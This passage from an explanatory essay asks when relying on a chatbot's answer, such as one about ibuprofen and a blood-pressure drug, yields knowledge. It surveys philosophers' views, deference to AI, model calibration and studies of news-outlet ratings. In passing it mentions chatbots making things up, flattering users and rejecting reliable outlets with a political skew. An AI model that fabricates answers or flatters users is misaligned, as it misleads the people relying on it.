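The evidence for the last step comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to search for themselves. In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine chose the right car on the question the AI tool tended to get wrong, compared with 47% of people using the tool. The two groups were about equally accurate on the other questions, but people took 3.4 minutes per question with the search engine and 1.6 with the AI tool. In the medical experiment, people without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, were about twice as accurate on the questions the AI got wrong as people who saw its plain answers. They were about 11 points less accurate on the questions it got right, so it is better to use a search to check the chatbot's answer than to replace it.

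The man with the sore back could therefore ask the chatbot about ibuprofen, make sure the answer accounts for his blood-pressure drug and his kidneys, and then look up the combination on a national health service's website. If the page contradicts the answer or doesn't cover his case, he should call a pharmacist before taking the tablet.

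## When relying on a chatbot gives knowledge

Suppose the man with the sore back asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. It correctly tells him that ibuprofen is risky with his blood-pressure drug, and he believes it without checking. The chatbot gets 95% of such questions right, but he couldn't have told this answer from a wrong one. Philosophers disagree about whether he now knows that the combination is risky or merely has a true belief. Nobody would call a true belief reached by tossing a coin knowledge, so the dispute is about what he needs besides being right.

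### Five ways to judge a source

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considered five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argued that chatbots weaken each of them. One way is to give more credit to established sources, but Magnus denied that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk and no model of the world they talk about. Another is to give more credit to writers who sound like experts, but a chatbot can write in an expert's style whether or not it is right.

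Readers can also judge the content. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it once attributed the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis, an error readers can spot from the name alone. But this check catches only absurd answers, since a plausible one may still be an unmarked guess. Testing a chatbot on what one already knows can also mislead. ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, which philosophers of science have discussed widely, and then get the closely related thesis wrong. The test is more reliable with a human expert, because it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did.

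The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thought that asking more chatbots, or the same one again, adds little, and that someone who consults traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot. The man with the sore back didn't compare sources, and he knows too little pharmacology to judge the content. According to Magnus's survey, he has no good reason to believe the answer.

Some of these objections have weakened. Magnus's example came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and chatbots now often link to pages whose authority a reader can judge. Repeating a question is also more useful than Magnus allowed, since agreement among a model's answers can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. The lack of an author can't be the whole problem either, because Magnus believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although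 no person has told him so.

His objection to relying on a measured success rate is harder to answer. A chatbot's accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question, so a single percentage may not apply to the question at hand. Suppose 80 of every 100 questions about medicines concern common combinations, which the chatbot gets right 99% of the time, and 20 concern rare ones, which it gets right 79% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but that figure describes neither group, so the man would need to know which kind of question he had asked.

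### A tool that reads like a speaker

Heersmink and colleagues describe chatbots as cognitive artifacts, objects that help with mental tasks, like calendars or navigation systems. Experienced users stop noticing a good tool, and chatbot users likewise focus on the answer rather than the process that produced it. But users can also experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person, and may then judge its output by the standards they apply to human speakers.

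Philosophers hold two main views of those standards. The first is that a listener may believe what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it. Tyler Burge defended this view by arguing that an intelligible statement indicates a rational source. The chatbot's answer is intelligible, but Heersmink and colleagues deny that it comes from a rational source. If the man has heard that chatbots make things up, he has a reason for doubt anyway.

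On one view, a user needs positive evidence that a chatbot is reliable. Smooth, confident prose can look like such evidence, but it isn't enough to justify believing an answer. A test showing 95% accuracy on similar questions would be much better evidence, and a user who had seen it could be justified in believing the answer.

Alvin Goldman suggested five things a layperson can consider when experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what other experts think of them, their track record, and their interests and biases. Heersmink and colleagues argue that these are hard to apply to chatbots, because companies disclose little about the training data and even specialists can't fully explain a particular answer. They accept that human thinking is opaque too. A track record is the easiest of the five to obtain, since researchers can test a chatbot on questions with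 known answers without looking inside it.

### Reliability and reasons

Goldman also developed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't defend it. A child who sees a dog in the garden knows it is there without knowing how eyes work. The man may likewise know about ibuprofen if asking this chatbot is a reliable way to form beliefs about medicines.

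An accuracy of 95% isn't enough to show that relying on a chatbot gives knowledge, though. Someone with one of the 20 tickets in a raffle has a 95% chance of losing, but most people wouldn't say they know before the draw that their ticket will lose. The odds would be the same whichever ticket was going to win.

A chatbot's answer can have a closer connection to the facts. If the model produced the answer that ibuprofen is risky because pharmacologists found that it is and wrote about it at length, the answer would probably have been different had they found the opposite. If the answer was only a lucky guess, the man is more like the ticket holder. A reliabilist can therefore say that he may know that ibuprofen is risky without being able to tell that he knows it.

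Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that knowledge requires reflective grounds as well as reliability. The distinction comes from Ernest Sosa, who called reliably produced belief "animal knowledge" and used "reflective knowledge" for cases where the person can also justify how they reached the belief.

Hila doesn't expect everyone to have such grounds for everything. Commuters can cross a bridge because engineers have applied standards that someone understands. People should understand the grounds for claims in their own field, and elsewhere they should keep assessing how reliable their sources are. So the man doesn't have to understand kidneys, but he does have to consider whether the chatbot is reliable about medicines. A pharmacist who accepted the same answer would have to understand the grounds for it.

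Hila argues that language models pass on what people have already reasoned out, without access to the reasons. If people stop reasoning because the answers are usually right, fewer of them will be able to catch errors, and future models will have less sound material to draw on. That danger may be real, but Hila's description of the models no longer fits mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

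Read strictly, the demand for understanding also implies that mathematicians didn't know the Riemann hypothesis was true when the Lean community certified the proof, because nobody could yet explain it. But they had excellent reasons to trust the proof checkers, so it seems better to say that they did know. Hila's view is compatible with this, since it allows for assessing one's sources.

### Deferring to an AI authority

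If the chatbot is right far more often than the man is, perhaps he should simply adopt its answers. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this idea using Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. Roughly, an authority is a source that is much better placed than the person to find the truth about a subject, and that the person correctly believes is able and prepared to help. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify if authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs.

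Linda Zagzebski and others have argued that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, a view called preemptionism. Their argument rests on the authority's track record. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of yes-or-no questions about medicines right, a man gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 32 questions in 100, and the chatbot will be right on 28.5 of those. If the man sided with himself on a random half of the disagreements, he would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 95% if he always deferred.

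His own opinion is still useful for deciding what to check. The chatbot's answer is right 98% of the time when he agrees with it and 89% of the time when he disagrees. The 32 disagreements contain 3.5 of its 5 errors. If he discards his own reasons completely, he loses this information.

Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is a strong reason that people weigh together with their own. They should normally defer, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

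- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- they have relevant information that the AI probably didn't consider

The last condition could easily apply to the man. If he has kidney disease and didn't mention it, the chatbot answered a question about a healthier person. When none of the conditions applies, Lange also tells him to defer, so in ordinary cases the two views recommend the same belief. The first two conditions require information that few users have. Lange accepts that few current systems easily meet the requirements for authority, and thinks narrow medical-imaging systems are among the closest.

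Other philosophers deny that AI can have this status. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert on whose predictions people are obliged to rely. Their conclusion, as summarised in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, is that AI can hold only weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models are indifferent to truth and can't take responsibility for what they produce. ("Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.)

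These are good reasons not to treat a chatbot as a doctor, but the man might still learn from it. A thermometer has no concern for truth and takes no responsibility for its readings, yet people learn the temperature from it. With a chatbot, though, he has no adviser who must answer for the advice if it harms him.

### How models and people rated news outlets

The idea of epistemia poses a more general challenge. Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word for plausible wording taking the place of evaluation, so that people feel they know something. In their main experiment, reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), they gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings, in which experts had judged 1,188 of the outlets reliable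 and 1,098 unreliable.

The models correctly flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models made this mistake most often with outlets on the political right. Given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash still had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. That suggests the models rely heavily on associations from training, much as a person trusts a famous newspaper without rereading its front page.

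Next, 50 Italian speakers and a set of AI agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 outlets that both groups rated, the agents identified every unreliable one, while the people's verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. But the agents also rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable, so identifying every unreliable outlet is weak evidence that they can tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

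Both the agents and the people put factual accuracy first. The agents also gave high priority to whether an outlet disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people cared more about emotive language and professional writing. The people's greater attention to style supports epistemia as a description of readers. The finding is weaker evidence about how models judge, because the researchers observed the models' verdicts and explanations but had to infer the process behind them.

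### Seven claimed differences

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that human judgment differs from a model's output in seven ways.

| Difference | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
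| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and alternatives | Follow correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Can't monitor uncertainty and must always answer |
| Values | Make commitments that have consequences for them | Predict words with nothing at stake |

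Some of these comparisons are uneven. In the comparison on parsing, Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that a model may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". That describes how text enters the model, but it is little evidence of what the later layers compute. Similarly, the human retina registers patterns of light, yet people can recognise their friends.

The differences in motivation and values are more plausible, since a model isn't harmed when it gives bad advice about ibuprofen. They bear on whether a chatbot can be a responsible adviser, but its reliability as a source depends on how often its answers are right and on what kinds of question. The claim about metacognition matters more to the man, because if a model had no information about its own errors, its answers could never include a warning about them.

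### Testing the claim about truth and uncertainty

Quattrociocchi wrote in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American) that a model can't know when it is making something up because it "cannot represent truth in the first place". Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly claim that a model distinguishes only between more and less likely continuations, and that its expressions of doubt are just more words.

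On realistic factual questions, a model's confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% if the model had no information about its own reliability. In one small test, the best models' stated confidence was about as accurate as that of a careful person with internet access.

A model's level of confidence can help identify errors, even though it is an indirect and imperfect sign. It probably depends partly on how well the training text supports an answer, which isn't the same as whether the answer is true. This would explain why models are confidently wrong about popular misconceptions. People also judge their own certainty by indirect signs, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

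Researchers have also looked for such signs inside models. Heersmink and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported a linear structure in models' internal representations of true and false statements. Roughly, a weighted sum of numbers inside the model can separate the true statements from the false ones. This shows that the model contains information about whether a statement is true, at least for the kinds of statement tested, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information whenever it writes an answer.

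Whether a claim is false also affects how models respond, sometimes when it shouldn't. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports that when users mention a false belief, models often correct it instead of acknowledging that the user holds it. This could be a nuisance in note-taking, where the user may only want the belief recorded. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply continue a conversation in the direction the user sets, although they do that too when they flatter people.

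A model must produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested eight models and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate a news outlet because they lacked information. Declining helps only if models do it on the right questions, and they are still far from perfect at that.

Mathematics is the hardest case for the strong claim. Magnus accepted that a model trained only on records of the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board. He argued that a chatbot's model of Othello would be part of a larger model of everything people say, including what they say about Shakespeare's play, and that this would sometimes cause it to make mistakes. But that is a prediction about how often chatbots make mistakes, and in making it Magnus concedes that a model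 of text can contain a model of what the text is about.

AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that a proof checker supplied an outside constraint, which their account allows for. But while a checker can reject bad steps, someone or something still has to find the good steps of a new proof, and that takes more than wording that sounds like mathematics.

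### What survives

Models therefore do have some representation of truth or uncertainty, but this doesn't remove the man's difficulty. The model may have had internal signs that its answer was doubtful or sound, but its prose usually conveys little of that information to a reader, so he is in the same position as he would be with a model that had no such signs.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because users receive a conclusion without evaluating the evidence. Patients who believe their doctors do the same, and Hardwig considered that rational as long as the chain of dependence ends with someone who has the evidence. Pharmacologists have evidence about ibuprofen, so the man's belief may rest on their work, but he can't tell whether this answer came from it.

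One can ask whether an answer has such backing without deciding whether a chatbot has beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model with no access to tracking data that states a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. The statement is unjustified even if the parcel happens to arrive that day. A chatbot that looked up the tracking number could give the same answer with good grounds.

The accounts of epistemia also differ on where the fault lies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk, while the *Scientific American* article calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. The experiments fit the second description better. Adding sources or highlighting doubtful figures changed which answers people accepted, although the model stayed the same. If the fault lay entirely in the architecture, these changes should not have helped.

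The man can improve his position by looking up the combination on a national health service's website. Suppose such pages are right 98% of the time, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and neither answer was more likely beforehand. If the page and the chatbot agree, and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is:

(0.95 × 0.98) ÷ (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 99.9%

He also gains a reason he can give to someone else, which partly meets Hila's demand that he assess his sources. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's errors are independent of the page's. If the chatbot just repeated that page, their agreement adds nothing to the 98% he could have had from the page alone.
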